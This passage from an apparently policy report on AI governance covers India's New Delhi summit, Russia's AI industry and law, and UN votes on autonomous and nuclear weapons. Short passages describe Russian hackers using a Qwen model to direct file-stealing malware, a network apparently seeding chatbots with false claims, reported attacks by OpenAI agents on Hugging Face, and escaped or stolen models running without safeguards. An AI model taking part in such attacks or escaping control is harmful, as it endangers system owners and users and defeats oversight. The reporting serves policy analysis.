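Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, drew the opposite conclusion from the same signatures. She told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises", and that American support showed the industry had approved the agenda. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) likewise found that the week brought much investment but few binding commitments. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer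 scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was milder, calling the promises "not completely inconsequential" and hoping governments would turn them into law.

Both judgements are partly right, and they would conflict only if India had to leave safety out to bring more states in. The evidence for that is mixed. In Paris, the Trump administration had attacked safety regulation, and it seems very unlikely that it would have signed a text like Bletchley's. Britain's behaviour fits this explanation less well. It had rejected the Paris statement partly because the statement did too little about national security, but it then endorsed a New Delhi text with no commitments on national security. China and India had also both signed at Bletchley, where safety was the whole agenda.

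The best evidence came seven months later, when Norway and Finland launched a call for mandatory testing of frontier models. Its first supporters included Kenya and Kazakhstan, as well as four countries that had not endorsed the New Delhi declaration (South Africa, Türkiye, Bahrain and Moldova). Strong language on safety therefore does not necessarily deter countries outside the rich world, though it does seem to deter the United States and China, neither of which joined the call. India got both to sign its declaration, but the text does not call on companies in either country to do anything.

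### The safety sessions

Participants at the New Delhi summit discussed catastrophic risk mostly at side events. AI Safety Connect, which holds meetings at each AI summit and at the UN General Assembly, ran a day of panels and a closed workshop. On 20 February it held an hour-long meeting of ministers and officials, recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The ministers on the panel came from Singapore and Malaysia. No Indian official is among the speakers, although an Indian charity, the Digital Empowerment Foundation, was a co-host.

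Eileen Donahoe, a former US envoy for digital freedom, argued that middle powers could pool their resources, use the size of their markets and try out new kinds of regulation, and that without them safety would remain talk. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said that a small state cannot dictate rules for systems that come from elsewhere, but can turn scientific findings into workable policy. Her example was aviation, where regulators decide how far apart aircraft must be on a runway only after long research and simulation. AI has few such tested numbers, and she wanted countries to produce them together so that companies would not face a different standard in each market.

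Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, warned that standards have no effect without an agency that can enforce them, a warning that applies equally to India. Malaysia had used its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, to start a regional AI safety network, and he wanted permanent institutions to support it.

The most concrete proposal came from Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He considered shared incident reporting the most urgent piece of safety infrastructure, and thought a common reporting format could grow into an international response centre. Such a centre could give middle powers warnings that the planned US-Chinese channel would not. But it would depend on reports from American and Chinese laboratories, which Cormann could not compel to report.

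Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, thought the race between those laboratories was the main danger and called for a slowdown. He doubted that investors could bring one about, because the companies can easily replace any money an investor withholds. That leaves the task to governments, but the two that mattered most had agreed only to voluntary measures at this summit.

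### From Geneva to the demand for a seat

India spoke more firmly about risk during 2026, but its main demand did not change. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 7 July, the junior foreign minister Kirti Vardhan Singh called for human oversight, respect for human rights and the prevention of misuse. According to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he presented these as principles of the February summit, although the summit's declaration mentions none of them. He argued that developing countries must close their capacity gaps before they can take a meaningful part in governing AI. He also praised the UN as the right place to reach agreement and warned against letting technology "outrun diplomacy".

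Foreign minister S. Jaishankar returned to the theme in September, the week world leaders gathered at the UN. Outlook India's *'Need Greater Inclusion'* reports that he urged developing countries to use their existing platforms so that "our concerns do not get deprioritised". He wanted them to share home-grown AI tools, and complained that international organisations had themselves become a problem to solve.

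At a trade conference in New Delhi on 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, said India and other countries must be part of the consultation that produces AI safety rules (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had just agreed to hold talks on AI risk. Shrivastava referred to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, and said there was a dire need for regulation and guardrails. A day later his minister promised a consultation paper on an Indian law.

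The demand is reasonable, but India would bring little technical evidence of its own to such talks. At the same conference, Mayank Vatsa, an AI researcher at IIT Jodhpur, pointed out that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing how safely models behave. To help fill this gap, Singh and colleagues suggest that governments at the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, could discuss an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, that would audit AI models independently for everyone. Countries and start-ups that cannot afford their own evaluations would have access to the results.

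India had a chance to support something similar in September, the Norwegian-Finnish call. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and to give every region access to trusted evaluation, and it warns against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. These points are close to India's own demands, but the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) does not list India among the first 22 signatories. Twenty-eight countries had endorsed the call by the start of October, according to The Indian Express' *Don't wait for consensus on AI governance*, and it is unclear whether India was one of the newcomers.

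The call is also for mandatory testing before release and for work on an international body that could verify compliance. India had not accepted either at home by September, and the United States opposed international control outright. India may have hesitated for either reason, or simply because it wanted more time.

### Working with rival blocs

India avoids exclusive alliances and joins groups led by rival powers, which Indian analysts call *multi-alignment*. It belongs to BRICS with China and Russia, and to the Quad, a security partnership, with the United States, Japan and Australia. Fortune reports that India joined the US-led Pax Silica on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit in February. India also signed a bilateral declaration with the United States supporting an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

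Seven months later India hosted the BRICS summit, where the leaders called for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". Their declaration of 12 September, quoted in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026), also links access to AI with "safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability" and the mitigation of potential risks. India, Russia and China therefore endorsed words that India's February declaration had left out. The BRICS passage is no more binding than that declaration, but it suggests that American preferences influenced the February wording more than Chinese or Russian ones did.

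India's good relations with all sides have brought it recognition and some business. BRICS leaders congratulated it on the AI summit and welcomed a proposed "Risk Lab" for its GIFT City financial centre, according to *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda* (Abrar, 2026). These relations also helped India gather the February signatures, which neither Washington nor Beijing could easily have done.

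Pax Silica has given India less security of supply than membership of a US-led group might suggest. India had been a member for about four months when the American export order cut Indian users off from two Anthropic models in June. Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*, reports that, according to New Delhi, Washington then pledged that access would continue. Washington can withdraw that pledge as quickly as it issued the order. The Indian Express' *In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities* therefore advises India not to rely too heavily on American technology, and to keep Chinese models out of government systems, critical infrastructure and sensitive data. To do both, India would need models of its own that are good enough to use instead.

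More seriously, membership of many groups did not get India into the talks that mattered most. Xi offered BRICS members in Delhi open access to AI and a place in China's new AI organisation, and barely ten days later he was in Washington to discuss the dangers of AI with Trump. Raja Mohan, in *AI is now a great-power game. That poses a test for India*, compares this with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear weapons and space while they negotiated rules that affected everyone else. One of those rules was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognised five nuclear powers. India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, never joined. Raja Mohan still thinks India should welcome any US-Chinese agreement that makes AI less dangerous, and he is right, because an accident between the two countries could hurt India whether or not it had taken part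 in their talks.

The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) is more hopeful about India's position because American and Chinese companies compete for markets, which limits how far their governments can collude and gives a large buyer some leverage. That argument is convincing for prices, investment and access to models, but less certain for safety. A supplier who fears losing India to a rival may offer fewer restrictions as readily as better safeguards, so India would have to ask for the safeguards.

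## Russia's AI capability and its position on international rules

The leading American AI companies do not offer their models in Russia. Russian companies build their own, with fewer chips than their American and Chinese rivals and a lot of help from China. These models work well in Russian but are some way behind the frontier, so Russia has little influence over how the most capable systems develop. It has more influence over AI agreements at the UN, and its intelligence services can misuse models built in other countries.

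### The models of Sber and Yandex

Sber, a state-controlled bank, makes the GigaChat family of models, and the search company Yandex makes YandexGPT and the assistant Alisa. Both have a large home market. Alisa and GigaChat have overtaken their American and Chinese competitors among Russian users, according to *«Алиса AI» и «ГигаЧат» обогнали ChatGPT, DeepSeek и Gemini* (VerKo, 2026).

Russian models get their best results on SLAVA, a test that Russia's Presidential Academy, a state university, designed to measure "worldview sovereignty". Its 14,000 questions on history, society, politics, geography and national security come from official school and state examinations, according to Vedomosti's *Российские ИИ-модели заняли весь топ-6 в бенчмарке SLAVA* (2026). The score depends partly on factual accuracy and partly on whether the answers fit national values. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI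 and China's Alibaba held the top three places in November 2024, but by January 2026 models from Yandex and Sber held the top six.

Inc. Russia reports that researchers at ITMO, a university in St Petersburg, studied 16 Russian models and 12 benchmarks, and pointed out that the SLAVA ranking does not show how well a model handles programming, mathematics or scientific research. Those skills matter most for catastrophic risk because they determine how much a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

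Sber has published results on MERA, a wider set of Russian-language tests. *GigaChat Family* (2025) reports an overall score of 0.67 out of 1 for GigaChat 2 MAX, Sber's best model at the time. The same model scored 0.948 on a part of MERA that checks whether a model prefers harmless answers to harmful ones. That score is limited evidence about how dangerous the model is, because the test does not measure what a determined user could get it to do.

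Russia's flagship model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which Sber released in July 2026, is a better guide to the present gap. According to Sber's announcement, in SIA's *Сбер представил GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the model can search for information, write and run code, and call on other services to finish a task. Sber also claims that it comes close to DeepSeek 3.2 on some measures, at little more than half the size. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released that model more than half a year earlier, in late 2025.

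Sber's head, Herman Gref, told a cybersecurity conference in September 2026 that developing AI in Russia was very difficult under present conditions, and Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex, agreed. BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026) describes this as an admission that Russia lags behind China and the United States. Less than two months later, Prime's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reported that Vladimir Putin had told reporters in Shenzhen that Russia had "global" advantages in AI. Putin offered no test results to support this, and the people who build the models are more reliable sources on the subject.

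### Chips, data and specialists

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies have banned the sale of advanced chips to Russia, whose own factories cannot make them. Some chips still reach Russia through third countries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had exported 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia between April and August for about $300 million. A server of that type holds eight AI processors, so the shipments could have contained almost 9,000 processors. India does not apply American or European sanctions, so it has influence over Russia's computing power, though Indian officials rarely discuss this.

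Smuggled or re-exported chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support. The ITMO researchers found that limited access to advanced hardware makes each new Russian model more expensive to train.

Russian companies publish little about their data centres, so the government's targets are the best indication of scale. The national AI strategy, as Putin revised it in February 2024, put the combined power of Russian supercomputers at 0.073 exaflops in 2022 (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second) and set a goal of at least one exaflop by 2030. At one exaflop, reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take more than three years. But supercomputer ratings usually count high-precision arithmetic, and the same chips can do the simpler arithmetic of AI training perhaps fifteen times faster. At 40% of that faster speed, it would take about half a year. India's public computing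 pool could in theory do it in two months, and frontier developers passed the threshold long ago.

Electricity is less of a problem for Russian AI companies than access to processors. In November 2026 Putin ordered the development of large and small nuclear power plants for AI, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), but more power will be of little use to companies that can't buy processors.

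China is the obvious alternative supplier, and the Kremlin has made cooperation with it official policy. On 1 January 2025 the Kremlin published Putin's order to the government and Sber to develop joint AI work with China. Russian developers also build on Chinese models whose trained parameters anyone can download. T-Bank, one of Russia's largest private banks, built its T-Pro model on Alibaba's Qwen. Key4biz's *Trump*, an Italian analysis of the Shenzhen meetings, warns that cooperation with China may both widen Russia's options and deepen its dependence.

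Relying on a downloaded model is fairly safe for a Russian company, because Alibaba cannot switch it off. But Alibaba could decide not to publish the next version, and the company would then have to build on the old one with its own chips.

Russian-language training data is also scarce. ITMO estimates that the Russian-language internet is a tenth to a twentieth the size of the world's total, and much of it is duplicate or poor text. The researchers think a good general model needs only 5% to 30% Russian material, and CNews' *Ограничение данных для российских моделей приведет к потере их конкурентного преимущества* (2026) reports their warning that models cut off from foreign-language data would fall further behind. Staff from Sber and Yandex, which both want easier access to data, took part in the study, but its point that English is the main language of science is hard to dispute.

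Many of the people who could narrow the gap have left Russia. Digital minister Maksut Shadaev told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad, though he said most still worked for Russian companies. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024 and kept several international units, including a cloud company now called Nebius. Engineers who learned to run large clusters at Yandex now run them at Nebius, which signed a contract in September 2025 worth more than $17 billion to supply computing power to Microsoft, an American frontier developer's main partner.

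### A strategy for adoption and a law for domestic models

Russia's national AI strategy dates from October 2019 and runs to 2030. The 2024 revision reports shortages of computing power and skilled staff, and it measures success mainly by adoption. It sets targets for the number of AI graduates, companies' spending on AI and public trust in AI.

Putin set up a presidential commission on AI development in February 2026 to make state policy more effective, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026). On 26 November, at AI Journey, Sber's annual conference in Moscow, he proposed a new version of Russia's AI strategy and a national action plan. He gave the job to the commission, according to Al Momento's *Putin busca renovar estrategia rusa de inteligencia artificial* (2026). TASS's *IN BRIEF* reports that he proposed extending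 the strategy to 2036. This fits the text of the existing strategy, though some news agencies wrote as if it already ran to that year.

In the speech, Putin lowered Russia's ambitions for frontier AI. In 2017 he had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Now he argued that even the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority, which depends on how well people and machines work together. He said that giant computing centres need huge investments that may not succeed commercially, and that the banks funding them are taking a risk. He wanted investment to shift towards finished products that reorganise whole businesses, partly because Russia is short of workers. The Indian government makes a similar argument for putting applications first, but it presents this as a choice, whereas sanctions leave Russia with few alternatives.

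Putin still wants Russia to have its own foundation models. He said that foreign suppliers had already "pressed a button" on Russia and that this must not happen again. He was equally worried that a supplier might use its software covertly, or that a model trained on foreign values would pass them on to millions of users.

The AI law of July 2026 turns these concerns into legal categories. The digital ministry's first draft, in March, was broader, covering subjects from labels on generated content to liability for harm, and companies objected to the burden. CNews' *Власти скорректировали законопроект об ИИ с учетом предложений бизнеса* (2026) reports that the government also dropped the idea of banning foreign models. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the new version in two days, and the official text of Federal Law 243-FZ appeared on 26 July.

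The draft law applies to "large foundation models", meaning any general-purpose model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training). This threshold is low enough to include models that can run on a recent phone. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) describes two kinds of model that qualify for state support. A *sovereign* model is developed entirely by a Russian company. A *national* model may contain foreign components if they have an open licence, so models built on Qwen could qualify. Both must process and store users' data in Russian-owned data centres on Russian territory. They must also comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure that the government has yet to approve.

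In return, the developers get access to government data, according to Life.ru's *Путин подписал закон о разработке и внедрении ИИ-моделей в России* (2026). From March 2027, they may also train on lawfully obtained copyrighted works under special conditions, and the government can decide where only sovereign or national models are allowed. Thotahewage and Tarasenko expect the government to start with state information systems but warn that the list could grow. Systems already operating by March 2027 have until September 2032 to comply, if their data stays in Russia.

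The law says little about dangerous capabilities. It has no higher tier for the most capable models, and neither law firm nor newspaper accounts mention a duty to test a model for help with weapons or for resistance to shutdown. The only provision that might allow such rules is the government's power, reported in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальные чтения*, to set requirements that prevent risks in particular industries. During the first reading, Irina Filatova, a Communist deputy, complained that the bill dealt with the security of people, society and the state only in very general terms. A ministry official answered that this was a large subject and that the first proposals would be ready by autumn, according to Kommersant's *ИИ в законе* (2026). Other federal laws and presidential acts may set separate rules for fields such as defence, policing and state security (Moskva News Agency's *Госдума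 одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* lists more than a dozen).

By late November, Putin was more specific. According to Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026), he said Russia should avoid excessive bans but must limit the authority of AI agents and specify which actions they may not take without a person. He described this as work still to be done. If the government does it well, the AI agents that Russian banks and power companies use will pose somewhat less risk to them.

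### Sovereignty, the UN and BRICS

Putin said at AI Journey that "we need to determine the requirements for safety, quality and behavior" of Russia's own models, meaning that nobody else should. Abroad, Russia likewise argues mainly that each state should control the AI on its territory. It wants any common rules to come from the UN, where it has a vote and a veto, and not from Western groups such as the G7 or the Council of Europe, which expelled Russia in 2022.

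The two demands support each other. Most UN agreements on technology need broad consent, so they tend to be weak. Russia can also veto any measure that the Security Council would have to enforce. A government that wants no outside inspection of its models can therefore call for the UN to take charge with little risk that inspections will follow.

Russia has tried to limit what the UN can do. In September 2024 the General Assembly was about to adopt the Pact for the Future, whose annex on digital policy called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Russia proposed an amendment that would have barred the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. African states moved not to consider it, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to seven. The AI dialogue went ahead in Geneva in July 2026.

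Russia was more patient on cybercrime and did much better. The UN General Assembly passed its proposal for a treaty in 2019 by only 79 votes to 60, with the United States and the EU states among those opposed. Five years later, after long negotiations that changed the text considerably, the Assembly adopted a convention without a vote. Human-rights groups object that the convention helps governments pursue critics across borders. The precedent suggests that Russia could get an AI treaty onto the UN's agenda against Western opposition if enough developing countries wanted one too.

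BRICS is a friendlier setting for Russia. The group's 2025 declaration in Rio de Janeiro called for AI governance centred on the UN and consistent with national laws. In Delhi in September 2026, its leaders added a call for digital sovereignty. Russia, India and China all use that term, but they mean different things by it. India wants foreign investment and good relations with American suppliers, while China wants customers for its own technology.

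Russia is looking for customers too. At the APEC business forum in Shenzhen, Putin offered Asian governments Russian digital platforms and satellite communications, and presented them as a way to protect a country's data and technological sovereignty. KP.RU's *Путин прокомментировал конкурентные преимущества России в области ИИ* quotes his claim that Russia is a good partner for the many countries that want to develop AI. A government that wants to avoid dependence on the United States and China may find this attractive, but less so if much of the Russian model it is offered is Chinese. Russia's shortage of chips also limits how much computing it can sell.

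### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump, Xi and Putin met for about an hour and a half on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. It was the first time the leaders of the three countries had met as a group.

Putin told reporters that AI had been discussed, that it creates opportunities and threats, and that everyone had broadly agreed "to pay attention to certain areas" of its use so that they would not endanger security. He did not name the areas or announce any follow-up. Prime's headline, *Лидеры России, Китая и США договорились о безопасности использования ИИ* (2026), translates as "the leaders of Russia, China and the US agreed on the safety of AI use", which is much stronger than what he said. Reuters and The New York Times also carried the remark, but they were quoting Putin, so it has no independent confirmation.

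The joint declaration does not mention AI. Global Times' *Full text* (2026) has four points, on reform of the UN, supplies of refined petroleum, limits on the International Criminal Court, and nuclear risk, on which the three countries plan a dialogue. The court has had an arrest warrant out for Putin since 2023, so Russia evidently got a concern of its own into the text.

Little can be inferred from the missing paragraph on AI, because Trump told the same summit that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate the technology (WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk*, 2026) and was unlikely to sign a commitment hours later. But the United States and China discussed AI in more depth without Russia. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* reports that Xi, in his separate meeting with Trump, called for more communication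 between their two countries on AI security risks and said AI should stay under human control. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi both favoured safeguards, "at least on a minimal basis", although they had not discussed what that meant (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). Trump also met Putin alone for less than an hour, and the Kremlin's account of that conversation was about Ukraine.

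Russia also did not gain a permanent place in such talks. Putin said the three had not agreed to meet regularly, and Darik News' *Путин*, which carries the Reuters report, adds that nobody would be forced to carry out the decisions. The meeting did give him prestige. Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute thought it gave Putin a platform to legitimise the war in Ukraine, according to Arab News' *Trump says summit with Xi, Putin ‘making history’*. But the other two would have had no obvious reason to invite him if the subject had been AI alone.

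### How much Russia matters

An agreement about how companies train frontier models would lose little if Russia stayed out. Neither Sber nor Yandex is near the frontier, and sanctions make it hard for them to catch up. A developer trying to escape strict rules in California or Beijing could not simply move to Russia, which has power stations and good mathematicians but far too few processors. This could change if China began to sell Russia large numbers of its own AI chips, or if smuggling grew to many times the scale that Bloomberg described. Until then, the countries that control the chip supply can prevent Russia from hosting a frontier project.

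An agreement that depended on the Security Council would be in a worse position. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, ending fifteen years of work that Russia had itself supported. An international body that inspected AI developers under a Council mandate could end in the same way. The United States and China also have vetoes, and at present Washington is the more open opponent of international control. Governments that want inspections would do better to base them on a separate treaty or make them a condition of access to their markets.

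The danger from Russian intelligence services is more immediate because they don't need Russian models. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described a malicious program called LAMEHUG that arrived as an email attachment. Once opened, the program sent written instructions to a language model over the internet and received commands for searching the computer and copying its documents. CERT-UA attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen, which the hackers reached through the American platform Hugging Face. Neither a Russian safety law nor a ban on Russian access to OpenAI's models would have prevented this. The commands were fairly simple, and a competent hacker could have written them in advance, so the case is stronger evidence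 that the hackers are willing to use AI than that AI made them much more capable.

Theft of a frontier model would be much more serious, because a thief could remove its safeguards and run it without supervision. There is no public evidence that Russia has stolen one, but its spies have come close to the kind of system where one might be stored. Microsoft disclosed in March 2024 that hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service had used information taken from company email to get into some of its source-code repositories. Russia would still need many chips to run a stolen model at scale, but far fewer than to train one.

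Evidence on influence operations is more contested. A network of websites known as Pravda republishes Kremlin claims in dozens of languages, in such volume that some researchers suspect it is mainly meant to influence chatbots trained on web text. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues then ran their own test, published that August in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, and found such claims in only 5% of answers. They thought the chatbots cited Pravda sites mainly on obscure questions that few reliable sources had covered. NewsGuard had based its questions on claims the network was already spreading, which probably explains much of the difference. The lower figure is probably closer to what ordinary users see, though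 an obscure claim can quickly become important in a crisis.

Russia also presents itself as a target of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Putin said at AI Journey that specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because such attacks had risen sharply, and he warned that unrestricted AI could multiply human error and malice. He gave no figures and has an interest in making the claim. But Russian banks and power grids run on software with the same kinds of weakness as other countries' systems, and an escaped AI agent could exploit those weaknesses anywhere. Russia therefore has a reason to want incident warnings from American and Chinese laboratories. Other governments have little reason to trust it with detailed warnings, since a report explaining how an agent broke into a system would also be useful to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

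## India and Russia on autonomous weapons and nuclear command

India and Russia each have nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest armies, so what they let AI do in those forces affects the risk of a catastrophic war. In 2023 both countries voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. India has since moved towards the majority, while Russia has opposed every resolution on the subject.

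### The votes at the UN

The General Assembly votes on disarmament resolutions twice, first in its First Committee, where every member state has a seat, and then in plenary. The resolutions are not binding, but the roll calls show where governments stand. The totals below are from the First Committee unless marked otherwise and are given in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Resolution | Total | India | Russia |
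|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, November 2023 | 164–5–8 | Against | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, November 2024 | 161–3–13 | Abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, November 2025 | 156–5–8 | For | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163–5–9 | Not among the five opponents | Against |
| AI in nuclear command and control, October 2025 | 115–8–44 | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI in general, December 2025 (plenary) | 167–5–5 | For | Against |

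Only Belarus, Mali and Niger joined India and Russia in voting against the first resolution, according to the United Nations summary of the vote. That resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports that the 2024 resolution set up talks in New York for all states. The 2025 text returned to the forum India prefers, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and asked its members to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations".

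India thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns when it voted for that text. *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) called the CCW the right place to balance military necessity against humanitarian needs, and stressed that the experts there were working by consensus and without prejudging whether the result would be binding. India therefore changed its vote without changing its position on a treaty. The United States moved the other way, supporting the 2023 resolution but opposing those of 2025 and 2026, so India now votes with a majority that includes neither the United States nor Russia.

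Russia's reasons have hardly changed. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), its delegate said that the resolution would undermine the CCW's expert group. He also said that autonomous weapons can do some tasks better than human operators and make fewer errors, and that existing humanitarian law already covers them fully. He rejected any binding agreement or moratorium. India has made a similar argument about the expert group, but it has not ruled out a treaty.

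Mexico introduced the resolution on nuclear command. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI (United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025)). None of the nine nuclear-armed states had supported the draft in committee, where Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it and China, India and Pakistan abstained (UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025)).

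India had told the same committee a week earlier that AI in nuclear command "raises questions" and that humans would take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN. India's foreign secretary repeated the promise in February 2026 (News On AIR, 2026). *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) finds that the resolution and India's statement both reflect the conviction that human judgement must stay at the centre of nuclear decisions. But the promise is narrower than what the Assembly demanded, because a prime minister could take the final decision personally and still rely on a warning that a machine had filtered, ranked and explained.

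The United States, Britain and France have also publicly promised to keep humans in the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China and the United States agreed on similar wording in 2024. Russia had published no comparable pledge when it voted. It set out its wider objections six days after the committee's nuclear vote, before a vote on military AI in general. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called "responsible use" a Western concept whose criteria are unknown to humanitarian law, and said the sponsors exaggerated the risks. He also said it was counterproductive to apply human rights law to military AI. India supported the resolution but agrees with Russia about human rights law, because India accepts no obligations under that law in armed conflict (Permanent Mission of India to the UN).

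### The consensus rule and the Geneva conference

The CCW dates from 1980 and restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agenda, a mandate to negotiate, or a finished text. A new protocol binds only the states that join it. Russia could therefore stay out of a protocol that others adopted, but the consensus rule also allows it to stop them from adopting one in the CCW.

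Russia was less isolated at the Review Conference of December 2021, when India and the United States shared its doubts about the need for a treaty, according to a Reuters report carried by NewsTes (2021). By September 2026 the members had at least agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Agreement required a weaker text. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a draft in Geneva and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026).

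The next Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and stopped the same morning. Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the EU and civil society groups, and without its consent the conference had no agenda (The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*). The dispute forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed to start negotiating rules at once and wanted to finish within a year.

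Instead, on 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an international instrument by consensus. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, so a Russian objection could still prevent that. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding agreement was "still open", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the outcome "pushing the can down the road".

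Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had delayed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, while the American delegation looked for wording everyone could accept. The Insider (2026) summarises that account and adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. Without Russia, the conference would have started on time and might have produced a stronger mandate, but probably not a binding treaty, because the United States and Israel also opposed one.

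India is not on the Guardian's lists of supporters and opponents, as RBC-Ukraine reports them. But without having to block anything itself, India got a result very close to the position it took a year earlier: work inside the CCW, decisions by consensus, and no settled answer on whether the outcome would be legally binding.

States that want stricter rules could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Governments dissatisfied with its rules on landmines did this to agree the 1997 ban, and the cluster-munitions treaty followed in 2008. Both treaties changed the behaviour of many armies, but India and Russia joined neither. India still argues that states with long borders need mines for defence until they have an effective alternative, and it would probably say the same about autonomous sentries and drones. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could keep them out of many armies and make their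 use less acceptable, but it would not include India or Russia.

### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The first took place in The Hague in 2023 and the second in Seoul in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The summits produce voluntary principles, so no state has a veto.

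The hosts of the summits in The Hague and Seoul excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Russia's complaint at the UN about "non-inclusive" formats is therefore accurate, though it had voted against the resolution that opened talks on autonomous weapons to every state. India sent delegations to both summits but endorsed neither text, and it appears not to have endorsed the third summit's text either. Reuters reported that only 35 of about 85 countries at that summit, in A Coruña, signed a declaration of 20 principles, and that the United States and China did not. The United States had endorsed both earlier texts, and China had endorsed the first.

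The A Coruña principles include human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. India could easily accept most of them, because its armed forces already have a framework for judging whether a military AI system is reliable, safe and transparent. Its reluctance to sign fits a long habit of avoiding rules it did not help write, especially the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For the countries that did sign, the summits are mainly useful for agreeing on tests and procedures. They do not restrain any of the three states most likely to use AI in a war against an equal, and Russia did not take part in them.

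### AI in the two armed forces

The best evidence about Russian military AI comes from wreckage. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published its examination of the V2U, a small Russian attack drone that the agency said could search for and select targets by itself. Its Chinese-made computer, built around an Nvidia processor, lets the drone navigate by comparing camera images with stored ones when satellite navigation is jammed. Ukrainian officers have found similar processors in some Russian versions of the Iranian Shahed drone.

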